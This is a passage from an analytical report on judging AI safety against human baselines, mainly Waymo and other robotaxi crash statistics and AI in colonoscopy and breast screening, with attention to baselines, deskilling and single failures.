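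If people judge AI in the same way, they may start counting less serious events as failures when serious failures become rare, and so overlook the improvement. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis causes 100 injuries and 400 near misses in a year, and a city office counts only the injuries. A few years later, the fleet causes 20 injuries and 80 near misses, and the office now counts both. The official total is 100 in both years, although injuries and near misses have each fallen by 80 per cent. If nobody counts near misses by human drivers, the fleet will also look worse than it should compared with them.

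Widening the definition can be reasonable, and Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good or bad in general. A regulator who has nearly eliminated injuries, for example, has good reason to study near misses. But comparing totals that rest on different definitions is an error.

Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 51 people who judged coloured dots in one round with feedback after each answer and another without. As blue dots became rarer, people called more ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice their growing share of false alarms. Feedback had the same effect in a second experiment,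 which used shapes. People who did the round with feedback first did not widen their definition in the round without it.

An investigator who finds out whether each collision injured anyone may therefore not widen her definition of a dangerous collision, and may even start to overlook dangerous ones when they are rare. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searching X-ray images of luggage missed many more guns and knives when 2 per cent of bags contained one than when half did. A reviewer who decides whether chatbot replies are harmful seldom finds out whether she was right, so her definition of harmful is more likely to widen.

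Unlike either reviewer, newspaper readers hear about the failures without seeing the many uneventful rides and conversations in between. The experiments therefore apply more directly to people who review AI systems for a living than to the public.

The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also cite a later experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. AI failures could become rarer and stranger at the same time, which might keep people's definition of failure from widening. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used AI failures.

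### When people become better or worse at the task

Many newer cars can brake by themselves in an emergency or warn a driver who drifts out of her lane. As these cars spread, human drivers become harder to beat. If their crash rate fell by 3 per cent a year, a driverless system that started with 25 per cent fewer crashes would lose its advantage within ten years, unless it improved too.

AI may also make people worse at a task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics began to use AI on some days to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the change, and in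 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compares two periods, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, however. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

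In one of several replies to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this shift need not be harmful. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance both with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off.

In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori argue that using AI with some patients in a randomised trial could distort the comparison. If doctors lose skill as a result, they will do worse with patients in the comparison group, and the AI will look more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen by six points in those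 trials, which nobody has shown, about three-quarters of the apparent gain would come from that decline.

A hospital that wants to know whether adopting AI was a good decision should therefore compare its doctors' performance with AI against their performance before they had it. Otherwise it credits the AI with repairing damage that the AI caused. But if the hospital is deciding whether to switch the AI off, it needs to know how well its doctors can work without AI now.

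Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
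|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using it.

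A third study followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, treats the Polish result as a reason for further study, not as an established effect.

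### One system, three verdicts

The choice of human baseline can decide whether an AI system looks safe. In an invented example, a driverless system causes 300 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and the average human driver causes 400. Drunk drivers account for 2 per cent of the human miles and 20 per cent of the crashes, so sober drivers cause 320 crashes in 98 million miles, or about 327 per 100 million. Driver assistance would prevent 30 per cent of those, which would lower the rate to 229. The driverless system is therefore safer than the average sober driver, but less safe than sober drivers would be with driver assistance.

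| Human baseline | Crashes per 100 million miles | Net harm of the driverless system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 400 | −100 | 25% fewer crashes |
| Sober driver | 327 | −27 | 8% fewer crashes |
| Sober driver with driver assistance | 229 | +71 | 31% more crashes |

Each row suits a different practical question. A city that wants to know what will happen when robotaxis replace the drivers now on its roads should include drunk drivers in the comparison, since drunk people may take robotaxis home instead of driving. A sober woman with a new car who is thinking of taking a robotaxi to work should look at the last row. A government that could require driver assistance in all new cars should also consider how many crashes that would prevent without any driverless vehicles.

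### How much safety people say they want

Many people say they want AI to be far safer than a human driver. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Shariff and colleagues put an American motorist's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident at 1 in 572, about the same risk as 52,000 flights at Noetel's rate.

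The survey is little help in judging how safe a robotaxi has to be, because it asked about AI in general and Noetel is mainly concerned with catastrophes. The gap in the title is based on forecasters' estimates of a 2 to 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, not on a count of deaths. In the survey, 80 per cent of people would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Unlike driving, such a risk has no human baseline, so people who want a very strict standard for it are not necessarily holding AI to a higher standard than humans.

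Other surveys measure how comfortable people are, not how much safety they require. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, found that 57 per cent of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car in 2024. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy. But Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they fear job losses most. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are uncomfortable with driverless cars but tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as those with human drivers. Better crash statistics may do little to reassure people who already believe this.

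Riding in a self-driving car might do more to change people's minds. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes about nervous passengers who relax soon after they get in, and who may then trust the car too much. People who already trust the cars are more likely to try one, so a survey that found riders more comfortable than non-riders would not prove that the ride had changed their minds. To test that, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a first ride, and ideally offer the rides at random.

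### Bias or reasonable demand?

There are good reasons to hold a machine to a stricter standard than a human. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a company's robotaxi, and the company profits from the risk it imposes on her. Human drivers also endanger pedestrians, but most of them walk too, so they face the same risk. No one can retrain every human driver, whereas the company can correct a fault in every vehicle it runs. People may tolerate human error partly because they see no way to remove it, and that reason applies less to software.

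A strict standard can also protect against mistaken estimates of safety. Shariff and colleagues cite RAND Corporation research which found that it could take billions of miles of driving to establish that self-driving cars are safer, and that smaller improvements take longer to detect. If a company claims a 10 per cent advantage, a regulator might reasonably suspect that the true figure is zero. The people in Shariff and colleagues' studies had less reason for such doubts because the question specified how safe the car was, but they may not have believed it. Only 23 per cent of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

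Profit and lack of consent cannot easily explain those studies' results. In the first study, Uber or Lyft provided the ride in both versions, and the passenger was free to refuse. The stricter standard for machines can also make passengers less safe. Someone who accepts a human driver at the 68th percentile but insists on the 79th for a machine will turn down a machine at the 75th and ride with the more dangerous human. Safety doesn't justify that choice, though she may have other reasons to prefer a human, such as wanting to protect jobs.

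Shariff and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect us. They cite an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. That choice makes sense only if harm from the vaccine is at least 100 times as bad as a failure to protect. A factor of 100 is hard to defend if the injuries are the same, though it is reasonable to give some extra weight to harm that a product causes. Companies may have made this worse, since advocates of self-driving cars have often promised to cut road deaths by 90 per cent or more.

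The dispute looks different if we separate what a company must do to improve its system from what it must prove before it may operate. In the invented example, suppose a city bans the driverless system until it matches sober drivers with driver assistance. If the system would have replaced average drivers, the city accepts 100 extra crashes per 100 million miles in the meantime. It could instead admit the system and require the company to investigate and reduce the remaining 300 crashes, which would still be strict but would avoid the extra crashes. For a rare fault that could affect a whole fleet at once, however, it makes more sense to demand strong evidence before the vehicles are on the road.

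## Deployed AI systems measured against people

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for researchers to estimate net harm from real crashes rather than hypothetical ones. The main obstacle to comparing them with human drivers is that Waymo for years had to report almost every crash, however minor, while human drivers don't report many of theirs to the police.

### How the Insurance Institute counted crashes

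In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund, published a study that tried to compare self-driving cars and human drivers on the same basis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with the 1,692 reports that companies had filed under a federal order between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies often filed several reports for one event, and merging the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, and two incidents with descriptions too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes.

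The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. The answer was yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases in which they didn't. They answered yes for 80 of the 736 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups, or 22 per cent of the total.

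Waymo's cars had nobody at the wheel in 64 of these 159 crashes. They covered about 50 million miles without a driver, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues compared this with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same four urban areas and years, excluding freeways, which the driverless cars did not yet use. People drove about 222 billion miles on the remaining roads and had 4.06 crashes per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent, and its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 per cent lower.

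| Urban area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because the numbers are so small. Waymo's cars had two crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 25 crashes, compared with 38 expected at the human rate. The true reduction there could be as small as 4 per cent or as large as 58 per cent.

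The result depends on how three people read company paperwork, which invites suspicion, and Hughes (2026) expressed some in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. But those judgments would have to be very wrong to erase the result. Waymo's driverless cars would have had 203 crashes at the human rate. They would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 (45 per cent) of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they set aside.

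Teoh and colleagues also found that, across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement for 16 per cent of the dismissed crashes, 42 per cent of those coded as maybe and 68 per cent of those coded as a clear yes. Adding back 16 per cent of the 308 dismissed crashes would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 per cent below the human rate. Dropping the crashes coded as maybe would lower Waymo's rate to 0.5.

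### What the raw count suggests

Without the filter, the number of driverless Waymo crashes rises from 64 to 372, or 7.4 per million miles. Waymo's cars then seem to crash 83 per cent more often than people, whose rate is 4.06. This is because the raw count includes every bump that a company must report, while the human rate includes only crashes recorded by police.

An older comparison, still circulating in July 2026, puts self-driving cars at 9.1 crashes per million miles and people at 4.1. It comes from *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015). The self-driving figure is for test cars with a human operator on board, nearly all of them Google's, and predates Waymo's public driverless service by years.

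Schoettle and Sivak analyzed 11 self-driving car crashes over 1.2 million miles. The self-driving car was not at fault in any of them, and in eight, another driver rear-ended it. Police across the United States recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers, which the researchers raised to 4.1 to account for unreported crashes. Because there were so few self-driving crashes, their true rate could have been anywhere from 4.5 to 16.3 per million miles, compared with 3.5 to 4.7 for human drivers. Because these ranges overlap, Schoettle and Sivak did not rule out that the self-driving cars were safer. Fortune (2015), however, used the unadjusted human rate of 1.9 and reported that self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash.

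The comparison has another flaw, which Waymo describes in general terms on its safety page. When two human drivers collide, national statistics record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company's fleet is nearly always on only one side of a collision, so each of its crashes adds one crashed vehicle to its total. Its crash rate should therefore be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Schoettle and Sivak's human figure of 4.1 counts crashes. Scaling it by the 2022 ratio gives roughly 7.3, which removes most of the gap with the self-driving figure of 9.1. In 2017 Teoh and Kidd tried an early version of the IIHS method on Google's cars and found a crash rate 64 per cent below that of human drivers.

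### Waymo's own figures

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues excluded most trivial crashes from their peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They counted only crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off, since companies and police both tend to record those. The study covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo has kept updating the figures with broadly the same method, and by June 2026 they covered 271.3 million miles.

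| Type of crash | 56.7 million miles | 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 92% fewer | 93% fewer |
| Injured cyclist | 82% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Injured motorcyclist | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% fewer | 96% fewer |

The results barely changed as the mileage grew almost fivefold, which is some evidence that the early results were not due to luck. The gain is smallest in rear-end collisions. Waymo estimates that people would have had 169 rear-end collisions with injuries over the same distance, while its cars had 88. Driving carefully can keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front, but it gives less control over the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found a similar difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than people did,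 but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often, and that second figure could be due to chance.

In the terms of the first section, Waymo's gross harm over the 271.3 million miles is about 183 crashes with injuries. Its human baseline for the same distance is an estimated 1,024, so net harm is −841. Waymo (2026) reports this as 841 people spared from injury, assuming that each crash would have hurt at least one person. Any error in the estimate of 1,024 carries over to that figure.

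How much safer Waymo seems than human drivers also depends on which outcome is measured. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The claim is fair for serious injuries, where a 95 per cent reduction leaves about a nineteenth of the human rate. The factor is between five and six for all crashes with injuries in Waymo's own data, and about three for the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study.

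### How much depends on the human baseline

Waymo and IIHS differ far more in their estimates of the human crash rate than in their estimates of Waymo's. The table compares Waymo's latest rate of crashes with injuries with the two human baselines, all per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars | People, according to Waymo | People, according to IIHS | Reduction by Waymo's baseline | Reduction by IIHS's baseline |
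|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% | 63% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times IIHS's. Part of the difference arises because Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Most of the rest comes from the areas each estimate covers. IIHS used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo weights each neighbourhood by how much its cars drive there, and they spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often.

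Waymo's approach better matches the conditions in which its cars drive, but Waymo developed it and benefits from it. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, though few readers will. In these four cities, Waymo's baseline implies that its cars prevented about 790 crashes with injuries, about 500 of them in San Francisco, while IIHS's baseline implies about 200. Applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to IIHS's figures raises the IIHS estimate to about 370.

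The lower estimates understate Waymo's advantage because they don't account for where its cars drive. Even so, Waymo's rate is at most about half the IIHS rate for human drivers in all four cities. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower is therefore secure, but the number of injuries prevented depends mostly on an estimate of how badly people drive in central San Francisco.

The claim about cyclists is less certain. Waymo's cars had nine crashes that injured a cyclist, against 65 expected. At IIHS's human rate for crashes involving cyclists, the expected number would be about 14, and chance could explain the difference between 14 and nine. Cyclists are probably much more common on Waymo's routes than across four whole urban areas, so the true expected number may well be nearer to Waymo's 65. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars collided with cyclists three times, a slightly higher rate per mile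 than for human drivers, but three crashes are too few to mean much.

Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that this comparison measures how people drive, not how well they could. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It has better data on the related complaint that its cars are newer than most. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so having newer cars explains little of the gap.

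Neither baseline adjusts for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. This probably makes Waymo look worse, since 41 per cent of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Road speed could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with only 8 per cent of human drivers'. That suggests Waymo's cars drove more on slower streets, where crashes tend to be milder, but without mileage for each type of street no one can calculate how much this affects the comparison.

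### Why deaths are still hard to judge

Defant gives the American death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in 3.2 deaths on average. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have no deaths over that distance about 4 per cent of the time, and at most one death about 17 per cent of the time. So a record of one death would be encouraging but not conclusive.

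The national rate is also the wrong comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's figures exclude, and counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On ordinary roads in the four urban areas, 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. The rate is probably somewhat high for a fleet of passenger cars because it covers every type of vehicle, including motorcycles.

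Six expected crashes are enough to detect a very large improvement. If Waymo's cars had been in none, that would be strong evidence, because an average fleet would have none only about once in 400 tries. Three crashes would be ambiguous, because an average fleet would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because it says it has too few miles for a meaningful test. It counts 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than expected, a 95 per cent reduction, which leaves about three. That total includes any fatal crashes, so Waymo's cars had at most about three on the streets it counts, though the total omits crashes for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any company's vehicles in the reports from mid-2021 to the end of 2024.

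Cars involved in so few serious injuries plausibly also kill fewer people. They would if deaths made up the usual share of serious crashes, and Waymo's cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and texting, which are common factors in fatal crashes. But a software fault could cause crashes unlike those of human drivers. A fault that appeared only at high speed or in rare circumstances might add deaths without adding many injuries. Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, and they cover only crashes that began with human mistakes.

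### Mileage, extra traffic and harms that are not crashes

Every rate so far depends on the number of miles driven, which comes from Waymo. No national rule requires companies to disclose it. The IIHS researchers took Waymo's figures as given, and they have some ties to the company, since Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for studies of this kind with several Waymo researchers. But Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than threefold for its true crash rate to equal the human rate in the IIHS study. A company would struggle to hide that from its insurers, though a regulator would do better to check the mileage than to rely on this argument.

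Waymo's cars drive many of those miles with no one inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Of these, 25 were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 18 of the 33 with passengers. An empty car has no one inside to hurt, so Waymo's injury rate would be lower even if its cars drove no better than people. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag goes off are down by 82 per cent, the same as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the result.

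Electrek argues that empty cars add traffic, and traffic causes crashes. The formula for net harm assumes that every mile the AI system drives replaces a mile of human driving. If half of Waymo's miles were extra, because the car was empty or the passenger would have taken a bus, the human baseline would predict 512 crashes with injuries instead of 1,024, and the net benefit would shrink from 841 crashes to 329. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. That calculation is not quite right. By Waymo's own figures, the benefit disappears only if fewer than 18 per cent of its miles replace human driving, which is very unlikely. But nobody has measured that share, and the calculation leaves out any crashes that congestion causes among other drivers.

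Crash counts leave out some harms. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance in Austin, and that the city's school district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since the previous August. A district official complained that people who get a ticket tend not to repeat the offence, but Waymo's cars kept repeating it. Waymo's statistics do include any collision with one of its stopped cars, as the company points out, but a patient can die because an ambulance is late, even without a collision. Human drivers block ambulances too, and without a count of how often they do, this harm can't be put on the same scale as the crashes.

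Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers? We Don't Know* (2026) is right about deaths and about self-driving cars as a class. But it is too sceptical about Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, because Waymo's rate remains lower than that of human drivers after every correction for which anyone has data.

### A randomised comparison

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier discusses a neurosurgeon's newspaper article that calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". The surgeon compares Waymo's record to a medical trial with results so good that doctors stop it early and give everyone the treatment. But a trial assigns the treatment at random, so the two groups tend to be alike in everything else, including factors the researchers did not measure. San Francisco's journeys were not assigned at random to robotaxis and human drivers, so the two sets of journeys may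 differ in other ways.

Researchers in Sweden have run such a trial for AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women. For half of them, chosen at random, two radiologists read each scan in the usual way. For the other half, software first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores, with the software marking suspicious areas. In an interim analysis, the AI-supported method had cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

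In the trial, radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, called interval cancers, were found between one screening and the next. They are the closest thing in screening to a crash, because they include tumours that the screening missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12 per cent fewer with AI. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18 per cent, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

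The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI. Some of the other 65 were probably slow-growing cancers that the next round of screening would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused any trouble, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Only a much longer follow-up that also counts deaths could show how many of the 65 belong to each group.

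Even with that uncertainty, the trial avoids most of the disputes about Waymo. The women screened without AI are the human baseline, so researchers don't have to estimate one from police files and traffic surveys. The same screening programme recorded the cancers in both groups, so mistakes in one group were no more likely to be recorded than mistakes in the other. The trial cannot show how many of the 82 women would have had their cancer found without AI, a limit that Kallus proved applies to experiments in general.

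A ride-hailing company with both robotaxis and human drivers could run a similar trial by randomly assigning willing passengers to one or the other. At IIHS's rates, human drivers would have about 15 crashes with injuries in ten million miles. If robotaxis had three over the same distance, the difference would already be too large to attribute to luck. Deaths are far too rare for such a trial to compare, but it would settle most of the dispute over neighbourhoods and times of day.

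### Good results for one system are not evidence for the next

Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to Waymo because they lacked the mileage data to assess its competitor Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in October 2023. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes with nobody at the wheel, but without its mileage, the researchers could not tell whether its crash rate was better or worse than Waymo's. Extending Waymo's good result to "driverless cars" in general, as a headline might, is therefore no sounder than generalising from one failed algorithm to others, as people did in Longoni and colleagues' experiments.

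According to Fortune (2026), Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, while human drivers would have had roughly four over the same distance by one estimate and 1.6 by another. The claim that Tesla's cars crash about eight times as often as people comes from the second estimate, which seems to mistakenly count a collision between two drivers once. Counting crashed vehicles instead gives about 2.6 crashes for human drivers, which would make Tesla's rate about five times theirs.

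That could be unfair to Tesla, because some of the 14 may be bumps that no person would report. If the researchers' filter removed the same share of them as it did of Waymo's driverless crashes, two or three would remain, and Tesla would be roughly level with people. The filter would probably remove fewer, because federal rules have excused companies from reporting the most trivial incidents since June 2025. Outsiders can't check, because Tesla keeps the details of its reports confidential. Most of the miles in Fortune's comparison were also not driverless. Electrek puts Tesla's total without a supervisor at about 380,000 miles as of July 2026, less than half the distance Fortune used. The figures don't prove that Tesla's robotaxis are dangerous, but they give no reason to assume that the cars are as safe as Waymo's.

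Waymo's past safety record does not perfectly predict its future safety either. The results combine many versions of its software, and a new version can introduce new faults. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where higher speeds make a mistake more likely to kill someone. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues used data only through December 2024, and by the time the study was published, Waymo's cars had driven more than four-fifths of their total miles after that date.

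The same caution applies in medicine. The Swedish trial tested one way of using AI in a programme where two radiologists normally read every scan. A hospital where only one radiologist reads each scan has a different human baseline, so it might gain more or less from AI. The benefit of the same software can also depend on who uses it, as it seemed to in the Norwegian colonoscopy study.

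## What a single failure can show

One more ordinary crash should hardly change anyone's opinion of Waymo. But some failures deserve a strong reaction even if they happen only once, and people who dismiss every alarming story as an anecdote will miss them.

### An ordinary crash and a new kind of crash

In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. A 65th crash over the same distance would raise the rate by less than 2 per cent, to 1.30. Luck alone could easily have made the total eight higher or lower, so one more such crash would not be a good reason to turn against Waymo.

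Now suppose that a car does something no car in the fleet has done before, such as driving off with a person trapped underneath. The fleet had gone 50 million miles without such a crash, but that never meant the true rate was zero. Statisticians handle this by starting from a prior, an estimate they hold before looking at the data. A common choice for rare events is to count as if half an event had already happened:

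estimated rate = (0.5 + events seen) ÷ miles driven

Before the crash, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 50, or 0.01 per million miles. Afterwards it is 1.5 ÷ 50, or 0.03. The single crash triples the estimate, whatever the mileage.

The factor of three depends on the prior. If the prior is equivalent to one event, the estimate only doubles, and if it is equivalent to a tenth of an event, the estimate rises elevenfold. The less an observer expected a failure, the more she should revise her estimate when it happens.

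In absolute terms, however, the strange crash and the 65th ordinary one each add 0.02 crashes per million miles. The strange one matters more only if it is worse, is likely to become more common, or reveals something about the rest of the system. Suppose that driving off with a trapped person does as much harm as 100 ordinary crashes. The strange crash then raises expected harm from the equivalent of 2.28 ordinary crashes per million miles to 4.28, an increase of almost 90 per cent. One more ordinary crash would have raised it by less than 1 per cent.

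This calculation is easy to misuse, because every crash is the first of its kind if it is described in enough detail. For example, a crash may be the first in which a Waymo hit a blue van on a wet Tuesday. A crash should count as a new kind only if it has a new cause that could recur. The estimate should also fall if no similar crash follows. In this example, it returns to 0.01 once the fleet has driven 150 million miles in total without a repeat.

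### One fault in thousands of cars

If a driver passes a stopped school bus because she is looking at her phone, we learn something about her but almost nothing about the driver behind her. But a software fault in a self-driving car can affect the whole fleet.

Suppose 3,000 human drivers each meet a stopped school bus once a month, and one driver in a thousand never stops. Together they illegally pass about three buses a month. If 3,000 self-driving cars run software that always misreads the bus's stop sign, they pass 3,000 a month. A real fault would probably depend on details such as the angle of the bus, so the number would be lower, but the first time a car passes a bus is still a warning about the whole fleet.

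According to Defant, Waymo's fault could cause a car to slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a car passed a bus in Atlanta. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo driverless vehicles continues following latest collision with student* reports that Waymo's cars were still passing buses in Austin after several attempts to correct the problem. A fleet-wide update helps only if the company understands the fault.

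An average success rate can reveal little about a fault shared by every copy of a machine. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses that killed or seriously injured them. Its designers had relied on software for safety checks that hardware had performed in earlier models. Most treatments went well, so a hospital that looked only at its success rate had no reason to stop using the machine. The first overdose was much better evidence of whether the machine was safe than all the successful treatments, because it showed that the safety checks could fail.

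### Four parts of the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the car hit her too. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

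The first impact justified little of this reaction. A human driver had started the crash, and a human driving in the Cruise car's lane might also have hit the pedestrian. A careful driver arguably would have slowed on seeing her still in the road ahead. But even if the Cruise car was at fault, this was a familiar kind of collision, and it should have changed the estimate of Cruise's crash rate only slightly.

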